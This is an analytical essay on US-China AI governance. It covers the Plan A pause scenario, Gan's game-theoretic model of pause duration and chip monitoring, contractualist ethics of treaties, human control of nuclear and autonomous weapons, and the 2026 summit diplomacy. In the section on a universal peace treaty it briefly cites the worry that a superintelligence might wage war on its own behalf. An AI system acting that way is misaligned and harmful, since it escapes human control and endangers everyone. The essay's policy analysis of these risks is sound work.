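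Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and argues that governments should therefore act early. This is persuasive for measures with few drawbacks, such as recording who owns AI chips, requiring new chips to report their location and funding work on monitoring. It is less persuasive for his suggestion that governments limit small buyers' chip purchases and encourage them to rent computing power instead. That would keep the hardware in a few places where inspectors could find it, but would also give a handful of companies more control over who can use AI.

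## A timed pause between two powers and how long it could hold

The most detailed proposal for a pause of a few years is Plan A, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his team of forecasters published in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It is a year-by-year scenario of what governments should do, rather than a prediction. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

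### The terms of Plan A

The two governments make their deal in 2029, about a year before AI can automate the work of AI engineers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), from a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, describes how the governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side can audit. All large training runs take place there. The necessary monitoring devices would take one or two years to develop, which is faster than most estimates for comparable tools.

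Through the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate, and existing companies keep training and selling models below it. Researchers publish their methods, so neither country can keep a breakthrough to itself. In 2035 both countries stop development, with AI systems at roughly the level of top human experts. They then use these systems, locked inside guarded data centres, to work out how to make more powerful AI safe, and development restarts in 2040.

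The planners want the pause to end because they expect the agreement to weaken over time. Political quarrels could destroy it, as they have destroyed nuclear agreements. A hidden project would have more time to succeed, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let small laboratories train dangerous systems.

China has a plausible reason to sign, since it is behind and the deal would enforce a tie. It is harder to explain why the United States would sign. The planners tried to make every other country follow its own interests, but they assumed that the United States would make good decisions. The scenario is therefore better evidence of what the American government could achieve if it wanted a deal than of whether it would want one.

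### How long a leader could pause alone

Even without an agreement, a leader could pause on its own. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that a leader six months ahead could stop for more than six months before its rival catches up. The rival advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. As the rival closes in on a leader that has stopped, there is less left to pick up, so its progress slows.

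Suppose a follower is 24 points behind the leader on a capability scale. Its own research adds 1 point a month, and diffusion closes an eighth of the gap each month, which at first adds another 3. It is advancing by 4 points a month, so it is six months behind. If the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap narrows, and the follower needs about 11 months to catch up. In general, if its own research adds *a* points a month and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, starting from a gap of *G*, it catches up in ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months.

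In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and together they imply that diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and works on safety, and to 27 per cent if both pause for 12 months. The rival's participation therefore makes little difference in the first year. But a leader that pauses alone has used up its whole lead by the end of that year, whereas two countries that pause together can continue. The risk is 7 per cent after 24 months of mutual pause and 2.3 per cent after 36 months.

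These percentages are based on a very pessimistic assumption about how dangerous racing is. They also depend on the danger ending once one country finishes developing its AI, perhaps because it uses that AI to stop other dangerous systems. If the second country's programme remains dangerous until it finishes too, the risk is 79 per cent even after a 24-month mutual pause, and 94 per cent after the leader's solo pause.

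A leader could also slow down without stopping. In the main example, if it spends about 0.85 per cent of its compute on making AI more capable, it stays ahead until it finishes. But development then takes almost four years, which gives the follower's less careful programme time to reach dangerous levels. As a result, the chance of catastrophe is still 67 per cent even if the leader spends a quarter of its compute on safety. Better security would help more. If it halved the rate at which the leader's ideas spread, the leader could pause alone for about 15 months, and the risk would fall from 29 to 18 per cent.

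### What monitoring must achieve and what it may cost

A mutual pause can last longer than a solo one only if each country can catch the other cheating in time. Gan calls the time available the response window, which runs from when a rival secretly resumes development to when it gains a decisive position. Within that window, the other country must detect the breach and restart its own programme. If the follower cheats, Gan sets the window equal to the time the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus any delay in restarting.

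Gan's main example calculates payoffs from invented values. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Full control over the future is worth 4, and the two countries split this equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither develops more powerful AI, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

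| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each country will race unless monitoring makes cheating unattractive. Let *m* be the rate, in findings per month, at which monitoring would uncover an actual breach, and let *w* be the response window in months. A country that cheats goes undetected for the whole window with probability e^(−*mw*), in which case its payoff is 3.2. If its rival catches it, the rival restarts and both get 1.0.

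Cheating is therefore worth 1.0 + 2.2e^(−*mw*) on average, and complying is worth 2.5. Complying is at least as good if e^(−*mw*) is no more than 1.5/2.2, so *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.383/12, or about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate the monitors would take 31 months on average to discover a breach, and would have only a 32 per cent chance of doing so within the year. This is enough to deter cheating because, compared with complying, a power loses more than twice as much if it is caught as it gains if it is not.

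Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff from the pause, by an amount Gan sets at 27*m*. A country will join only if the remaining payoff, 2.5 − 27*m*, is at least the 1.0 it would get from racing, so *m* can be no more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

An agreement is possible as long as the monitoring rate needed to deter a breakout is no higher than the rate the countries will pay for. The two rates are equal when the window is 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months using unrounded figures. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost each country more than it gains from the pause.

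### Why the window shrinks

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. The follower stays exactly as far behind in capability, but a secret programme that starts later has more compute and so catches up faster.

| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
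|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the window is shorter than 6.89 months, and both governments would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. This happens even though neither has cheated and the leader's visible lead has not changed. As in Powell's account of war, the cause is a shift in power, but here the shift is in what each country could do if it broke the agreement.

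A treaty that promised to detect any breach within a year would be adequate at the start of this pause but not later. If the follower cheated in month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, they would have met the deadline, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before they found out. Negotiators would have to shorten the detection deadline over time or end the pause sooner.

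### What changes the date

Gan varies the assumptions, mostly one at a time, to see how long the agreement could hold.

| Assumption changed | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot begin |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
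| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does not rely on diffusion | Cannot begin |

When monitoring costs less, the countries are willing to pay for a higher rate of it. Halving the cost lowers the shortest workable window to 3.45 months. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, and a breach begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the scheduled restart.

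Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In the main example, the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. If it agreed to match the leader, the simulated risk after a 36-month pause would fall from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk in the table of payoffs, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and each country is willing to pay more for monitoring. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research adds more than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring.

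The agreement is hardest to sustain between near equals. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind can catch up in 4.4 months by cheating, so deterring it requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Such an agreement could begin only if monitoring were much cheaper. If the two countries are equally capable, one that cheats takes the lead at once, and whether a pause can hold depends on how large a lead would be decisive. No pause could hold if a six-month lead were enough, but one could hold until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead were needed.

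The leader might cheat too. In the main example, Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement again lasts only until month 12.4.

### How much weight the dates can bear

The dates come from invented payoffs, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The paper is a preprint, and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is its only author. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and reports checking all the output.

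A more practical weakness is that deterrence in this model does not stop a country that decides to cheat. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout has a 68 per cent chance of success. Even at the highest level both countries would accept, a breakout on the first day of the pause has a 51 per cent chance. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take monitoring at a rate of about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what they would accept. If a government misjudged how much its rival valued dominance, monitoring would probably not stop the rival's breakout.

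Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, because neither country does better by complying if it expects the other to cheat. Even if Gan's conditions for a pause are met, the two governments would still have to trust each other enough to choose it.

The model includes only the direct cost of monitoring, in money and effort. It leaves out the harm that transparency can do to a country's security, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. If exposing secrets to inspectors added harm equal to three-quarters of the direct cost, the two countries could not agree to a pause even at the start.

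The agreement relies on each country's threat to restart its own programme if the other cheats, but a country may be too frightened to carry out that threat. If governments believed the 80 per cent risk from Gan's simulated race, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat would not be credible until 6.1 months of safety research had made racing less dangerous. The pause could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If racing carried a risk of just 28 per cent, the threat would be credible, but the countries would gain so little from cooperating that the agreement would fail within days.

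Overtaking a paused leader also might not be decisive. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months to restart. The follower gets ahead, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. The main example therefore describes a world where a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for instance because the follower could use it in a war.

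The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any particular date, because it holds in every variation that has a window. It follows from the assumption that compute keeps growing while capability stays constant.

### Hidden chips and spare compute in Plan A

Plan A differs from Gan's example in ways that affect how quickly the window would close. Gan's follower cheats by using its normal programme, which would be difficult if auditors were watching nearly all its chips. A secret project under Plan A could use only the chips it had hidden. The planners expect to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten, and think a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

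*Additional research for Plan A*, the planners' list of open questions, quotes a more detailed estimate in its comments. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could probably keep between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of the diversion. One reader worries that the median estimate, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, would be enough for a secret project to rediscover forbidden algorithms. A planner replies that the figure does not allow for the chance that inspectors find the chips. A hidden project can also copy algorithms much more easily than it can obtain more chips, so the plan lets compute grow but restricts algorithms.

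If auditors track every new chip, a hidden project's compute should stay roughly constant, and the time available to respond to it should shrink slowly. But Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that either government could break the agreement openly by taking over the audited data centres on its own soil. Under the plan, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would take a year at the starting level of compute could therefore take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

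A hundredfold increase between 2033 and 2040 is about one doubling a year, half the rate Gan assumes. At that slower rate, Gan's window would last roughly three years, still less than the five years Plan A needs.

*Additional research for Plan A* accepts that another version of the plan could limit compute instead of algorithms, and that this would be easier to enforce. It would also keep Gan's catch-up time from shrinking, since that time falls only while compute grows. But AI would then have to improve through better algorithms during the early 2030s, and those could leak to hidden projects. A compute cap that began with the pause in 2035 would avoid some of this problem, but it would leave already installed chips in place and give up much of the plan's promised economic growth.

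### Settling disputes without destroying the computers

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that the planners also answer Davidson's worry with "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would be able to destroy the other's AI chips, but would lose its own if it did. A government that broke the agreement in order to use its chips could therefore expect to lose them.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has almost no way to settle disagreements before they reach that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how AI might keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method because they could no longer rely on a single test of each system, while Chinese regulators think it is safe. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The critic asks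 why either country would accept such vulnerability without knowing what rules would govern the next dispute. One of the planners replies that open research and a mutual threat would still be better than the present situation, and invites suggestions for a better procedure. That comparison with an uncontrolled race is fair, but it doesn't show that governments would sign.

As under MAIM, each government would have to judge when a rival's AI had become too dangerous, and its experts might disagree. A government might also destroy the chips for other reasons. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI than America's, China could gain an advantage after both countries had lost their chips.

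The critique also doubts that China would want the deal. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots, so Beijing may not believe it is about to fall hopelessly behind. The planner concedes that this would weaken China's motive but thinks it would strengthen America's. That may be true of the decision to sign, but in Gan's model a closer rival makes the agreement harder to sustain, because it leaves less time to respond to cheating.

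Another objection is that if people run most of their AI in monitored data centres, governments could read much of what businesses and citizens do. The planner answers that the plan would still work if a much larger share of everyday AI use were private, and that a world with fewer AI developers and less public scrutiny would be worse. But the agreement would not force either government to protect its own citizens' privacy, and neither has much reason to insist that the other does.

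The balance of power would shift even if both sides fully observed a pause, because both economies would go on using the AI they already had. Astral Codex Ten notes that if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage within ten years. Plan A would confine such growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor. The two governments would therefore be negotiating over factories and robots as well as AI training, and Chadefaux observed that countries are reluctant to limit a source of strength that also makes them rich.

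The restart in 2040 depends on researchers finding reliable ways to control more powerful AI. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, explains that the pause could continue indefinitely if they fail. Kokotajlo does not expect them to succeed in time. One government might then want to restart while the other wanted to wait, and they would have to resolve this with far more compute available than when the pause began.

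## Terms each side could accept: contractualist reasoning and human control of force

In Plan A's scenario, the two presidents settle a dispute over a risky training method by threatening each other, because their governments never agreed on what makes a rule fair. Contractarian philosophers justify a rule by showing that self-interested parties would agree to it as a bargain, while contractualists do so by showing that no party could reasonably reject it. The difference matters most when one side is much stronger than the other.

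### Rules as bargains

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic contractarian argument in *Leviathan* (1651). People without a government live in fear of one another, so each has a selfish reason to give up the freedom to attack if everyone else does too. But keeping that promise is unsafe unless a ruler punishes those who break it. Hobbes noticed that kings have no ruler above them and face each other like gladiators. He did not propose a ruler over kings, because their subjects could still work and prosper.

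David Gauthier tried to do without the ruler in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that it can pay to be a conditional cooperator, who keeps agreements with parties that seem likely to keep them too. Take the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where mutual restraint is worth 4, racing alone 5, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. Let *r* be the chance that the rival is also a conditional cooperator, *p* the chance that two conditional cooperators recognise each other, and *q* the chance that a cheat fools one. Gauthier's argument then favours conditional cooperation if

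*p*/*q* > (2 + *r*)/2*r*.

If *r* is one half, a state has to be more than 2.5 times as likely to recognise a fellow cooperator as to mistake a cheat for one. If *r* is one fifth, the figure is 5.5. Governments are good at hiding their intentions, and an election or a coup can change those intentions, so states probably need verification to reach such ratios.

Bargaining power affects what the parties agree to. Suppose two states are dividing a good worth 1, and A could secure 0.6 by force and B 0.2. If they split the remaining 0.2 equally, A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3. If better AI raises A's figure to 0.8 and cuts B's to 0.1, splitting the remaining 0.1 equally gives A 0.85 and B 0.15. Gauthier tried to keep gains from coercion out of the starting point, but a state that benefits from threats has little selfish reason to agree to this.

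### Rules nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon set out the main contractualist test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). The test compares the strongest objection anyone has to a principle with the strongest objections others have to the alternatives. A person can reasonably reject the principle only if some alternative would burden no one else as badly as the principle burdens that person. A's greater strength might explain why B would accept 0.15, but it gives B no reason to regard that share as fair.

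Scanlon wrote about individuals, but John Rawls applied a related idea to whole societies in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagined representatives who choose principles without knowing their own people's size, wealth or military strength, so none can exploit an advantage. He thought they would agree to respect each other's independence, not intervene in each other's affairs, keep treaties, and go to war only in self-defence or, in grave cases, to protect human rights.

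Rawls included undemocratic societies that were peaceful and respected basic rights, but excluded aggressive or severely repressive "outlaw states". Washington and Beijing could each call the other an outlaw state and feel free to ignore its objections. Scanlon's version is less open to this abuse because it starts from individuals, and people in China and the United States have the same standing whoever governs them.

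Neither philosopher discussed rivalry over AI, so applying their tests to it is an inference.

### A rule against using AI to end another state's self-government

One possible rule is that no state may use AI to end another's self-government. The United Nations Charter already forbids the use of force against a state's political independence. This rule would also cover methods that need no force, such as taking over a country's computer networks or manipulating its elections until foreigners effectively choose its leaders.

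A contractarian would ask whether a rule against domination benefits each side. Suppose a state values dominance at 10, its own subjugation at −20 and continued independence for both sides at 0. If one state will dominate the other without the rule, and a state's chance of winning is *w*, the expected value of having no rule is 10*w* − 20(1 − *w*). At even odds this is −5, so both states would accept the rule. A state refuses it only if *w* is above two-thirds. Two governments that each put their own chance at 70 per cent would both refuse, although at least one must be wrong. Even if they agreed to the rule, the state that came out ahead would have no selfish reason to keep it unless somebody could still punish a breach.

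Under Scanlon's test, the answer does not depend on who is ahead. People who lost their self-government would be under the power of foreigners they could not remove, perhaps permanently. The dominant country's citizens would lose only an advantage by accepting the rule, which seems a much weaker objection. Rawls's representatives would have the same reason to choose the rule, since any of them might turn out to represent the weaker people.

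A better objection is that a country might have to dominate its rival to avoid being dominated, or to stop a project that could kill everyone. This supports only a narrow exception for self-defence, since disabling a data centre does not require replacing a government. People who live under a dictatorship might also reasonably reject a rule that protects their rulers, so the rule would have to protect the population from foreign control without protecting the government from its own citizens. Even then, governments would probably disagree about when foreign support for an opposition movement amounted to foreign control.

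The two theories therefore support the rule while both sides are unsure who will win. Once one side is confident of victory, contractarian reasoning no longer gives it a reason to comply. A breach would still be wrong on contractualist grounds, but that motivates only governments that care whether others could accept their conduct. Both theories give governments reason to settle the rule early.

### Agreeing on goals before deployment

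Suppose a state has convincing evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. Some writers on AI governance call this the rival AI deployment problem. The state can accept the deployment, threaten the rival with sanctions, sabotage or force, or negotiate an agreement beforehand. Great powers rarely accept such a danger quietly, and coercion could lead to war, so agreement is perhaps the least bad choice.

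Under the agreement, neither state would deploy an advanced system until it could show that the system was aligned, and the two would settle beforehand which goals such a system could serve. They should easily agree on medical research and clean energy, but neither would accept a system that spread the other's ideology. Many uses fall between these extremes. Research in basic physics could lead to new weapons, and even an AI meant to prevent global catastrophes might need to spy on other countries or interfere with their armed forces.

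Each state would also need some assurance that the other was complying. Each could inspect the other's training data, for instance to see whether a system had practised thousands of war games. They could also give notice of large training runs, or install joint locks, modelled on the devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, so that neither could start certain work alone. None of these measures clearly solves the commitment problem. Two years is also very short for a negotiation, since the SALT I talks alone took two and a half. And a state that is sure of winning the race has the least reason to let its rival help choose the goals.

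Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, propose a broader agreement. They argue that superintelligence would be especially dangerous in a world where war is still normal, because a state might use it for conquest or the system might wage war on its own behalf. Their treaty would therefore commit governments to end existing wars and start no new ones, and a further convention would cover cyberweapons and AI.

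States tried something similar with the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war, but Germany, Italy and Japan had all signed it before they attacked their neighbours. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that the pact made conquest illegitimate and helps explain why states have annexed much less territory since 1945. If they are right, the effect still took a world war and two decades to appear. A universal treaty would also leave the hardest question open, because a state that expected its rival to gain dominance could still call a preventive attack self-defence.

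### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have made more progress on the narrower rule that people should control the use of force. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this affirmation in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, but Russia had not.

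The agreement was easy to reach because it required little beyond what each leader would have wanted anyway. A president who let software launch missiles would give up personal authority over a government's most important decision, and a false alarm could destroy the country. The main reason to automate is fear that a first strike would kill the leaders before they could respond, and states with submarines that can survive such a strike have less need to automate. Most governments are therefore better off keeping humans in control, whatever their rival does. The statement also required no inspections, so it avoided the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe.

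Wider agreements have been less successful with the two powers. In February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, both joined about 60 governments in a general call to action. Israel attended but did not sign, and the hosts had not invited Russia. The United States also launched its own Political Declaration on military AI, which commits governments to legal reviews, testing, oversight by senior officials and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Almost 60 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. American officials dropped a provision on human control of nuclear weapons from the first version when they revised the text later in 2023.

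| Agreement or vote | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Joined | Joined |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Led it | Did not endorse |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Joined | Declined |
| Biden-Xi statement, Lima, November 2024 | Joined | Joined |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | Against | Abstained |

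The Seoul blueprint also called for human control of nuclear weapons, yet China turned it down two months before accepting the same principle in Lima. China evidently had no objection to the principle itself, but it may have disliked other parts of the blueprint, or preferred a statement between equals to a text that American allies had written. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not.

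### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

That fear is stronger for weapons used in ordinary battles. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if its operator chooses the targets and decides when to attack. Autonomy has military advantages because the weapon can keep fighting when an enemy jams its radio link and can react faster than a person.

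*Global, selective, or both?* describes the choice over autonomous weapons as a security dilemma. It cites a US commission on AI, which argued that the United States could not give up such weapons while its enemies were free to build them. The paper concludes that only global agreements would help, since a single outsider gives everyone else a reason to arm. That seems too strong, because the superpowers limited missiles without including every country when no outsider had a comparable arsenal. But autonomous drones are cheap, so smaller states and armed groups could give others a reason to arm much sooner.

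Most governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), the General Assembly passed its first resolution on these weapons by 152 votes to 4 in 2023 and another by 166 to 3 in 2024, but neither opened treaty negotiations. On 29 October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, while nine states, including China, abstained. China says it favours a binding agreement "when conditions are ripe", a position the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde considers deliberately ambiguous.

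The decision then went to the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. They met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November and could decide only by consensus. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end, which no other state supported. The United States wanted non-binding guidelines, and its plan allowed five years to write them.

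The parties eventually gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, insisted that a binding treaty was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Campaigners told the Los Angeles Times that governments were just delaying again (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, attributes the weak result to Russia's opposition. Diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays a Guardian report, distinguished Russian obstruction from the American delegation's search for an acceptable text. IBTimes UK lists France and Germany among the supporters of binding rules, but Antena 3 lists them among the opponents.

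The consensus rule makes the talks a contractarian bargain, in which any party can refuse for any reason, whereas a contractualist would ask whether the refusal was reasonable. Civilians have a strong objection to unpredictable weapons, because a commander who cannot predict whom a weapon will kill cannot take proper care to spare them. A state could reasonably reject a ban on all autonomous weapons, since ships rely on automatic guns to stop missiles that arrive too fast for a person to react. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restricting the rest, which seems close to what a contractualist would support. The ban on targeting people is the weakest part of this proposal, because a state could argue that an accurate machine might kill fewer bystanders than a frightened soldier.

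### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days before the Geneva talks ended. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both had agreed people "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

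The Chinese account in Global Times (2026), a state-run newspaper that relied on the official Xinhua agency, mentions no agreement on military decisions. It reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. Xi had already used that phrase during his White House visit in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

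Xi may have accepted the military rule in private and left it out of the public account, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a specific promise. Antena 3 reports that the United States also said the presidents had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, but this claim still comes only from the American side. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The reported agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a shared commitment than the Lima statement, which both governments published.

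Even Bessent's version leaves a lot unclear. The first half of his sentence covers every military decision an AI makes, while the second half covers only major actions. If a general orders 1,000 drones into a city and lets each choose its targets, a human has decided to launch a major action but not whom to kill. A single drone that fires without permission might not count as a major action, even if it hits a rival's warship and starts a war. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

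US and Chinese policies give little reason to expect a strict reading. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not always mean that a person approves each strike. China's definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons, submitted to the UN, covers only weapons that nobody can stop once launched and that meet several other conditions, so hardly any real weapon would qualify.

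Human involvement can also be nominal. Antena 3 reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there. One officer approving them all without a break would have had less than 90 seconds for each. Many people shared the work, but an army that uses AI to find targets faster will need more people to check them or will check them less carefully. In 2003, an American Patriot battery's software wrongly classified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and the crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines unless governments define which decisions people must make.

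Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to stay ahead. Neither country has to slow down, which helps explain why both leaders could accept it. The agreement is compatible even with a large expansion of military AI. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), and two Senate bills meant to preserve human accountability in AI-enabled warfare have not passed.

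### Whether a norm can hold without verification

No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, even though no treaty binding the nuclear powers forbids it and no inspector could prevent it. This is the main counterexample to Hobbes's view that promises without enforcement are only words. Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that mutual deterrence cannot fully explain why the weapons have gone unused. The United States fought in Korea and Vietnam against enemies that had no nuclear weapons, and she found that moral revulsion and fear of condemnation helped restrain its leaders. In 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was so frustrated by the taboo that he told colleagues they would have to destroy it.

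Others think the restraint is weaker than a taboo. T. V. Paul calls it a tradition, which leaders follow largely because breaking it would damage their reputation and encourage others to use the bomb. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory. Few preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, but about half did when it was twice as likely. In a later experiment by Sagan and Valentino, almost 60 per cent approved of a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Leaders may be more cautious than survey respondents, who bear no responsibility for the result. Still, the experiments suggest that the public would not reliably punish a president who broke the norm for a military advantage.

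Human control of nuclear launches has a good chance of lasting because it barely depends on a norm. On the battlefield, the outlook is much less encouraging, because breaches would be harder to detect than breaches of the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Everyone would know within hours if a state had used a nuclear weapon, and most people would recognise it as a breach, but nobody can tell from a crater whether a person approved the strike. A software update that no satellite could see might turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one, so a government that suspected its rival of cheating could neither prove it nor be reassured. The Soviet Union hid a much larger breach of the ban on germ weapons for almost two decades.

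Governments could make the norm easier to check by keeping secure records of who approved each attack and when. After an accident, a state could show a neutral panel the record for that one attack instead of opening its whole arsenal to inspection. It would have to trust the panel with some evidence of how its forces find and choose targets, and its rival would have to believe the record was genuine.

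## The talks between the United States and China in 2026

Trump and Xi reached the understanding on military decisions at their third meeting of 2026. They had already met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September, and they expect to meet again in December at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) major economies in Miami. They spent much of their time on trade and the war in Iran. The two governments agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

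### From Beijing to Washington

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that the two countries would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The results on AI were less clear. A commentary from Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks, but DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of US-based specialists hosted at Stanford University, called the promise of the new channels for dialogue uncertain.

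Bessent said that month that he doubted the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to write American practices and values into the rules and then spread them to the world. A rival that accepts another country's rules because it is behind has a reason to reopen them once it catches up.

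The mood in Washington was hostile just before Xi's visit in September. On 8 September Bessent said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). The same day, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of data that models process) from American AI models, possibly with their government's knowledge. Yet by 24 September officials from the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

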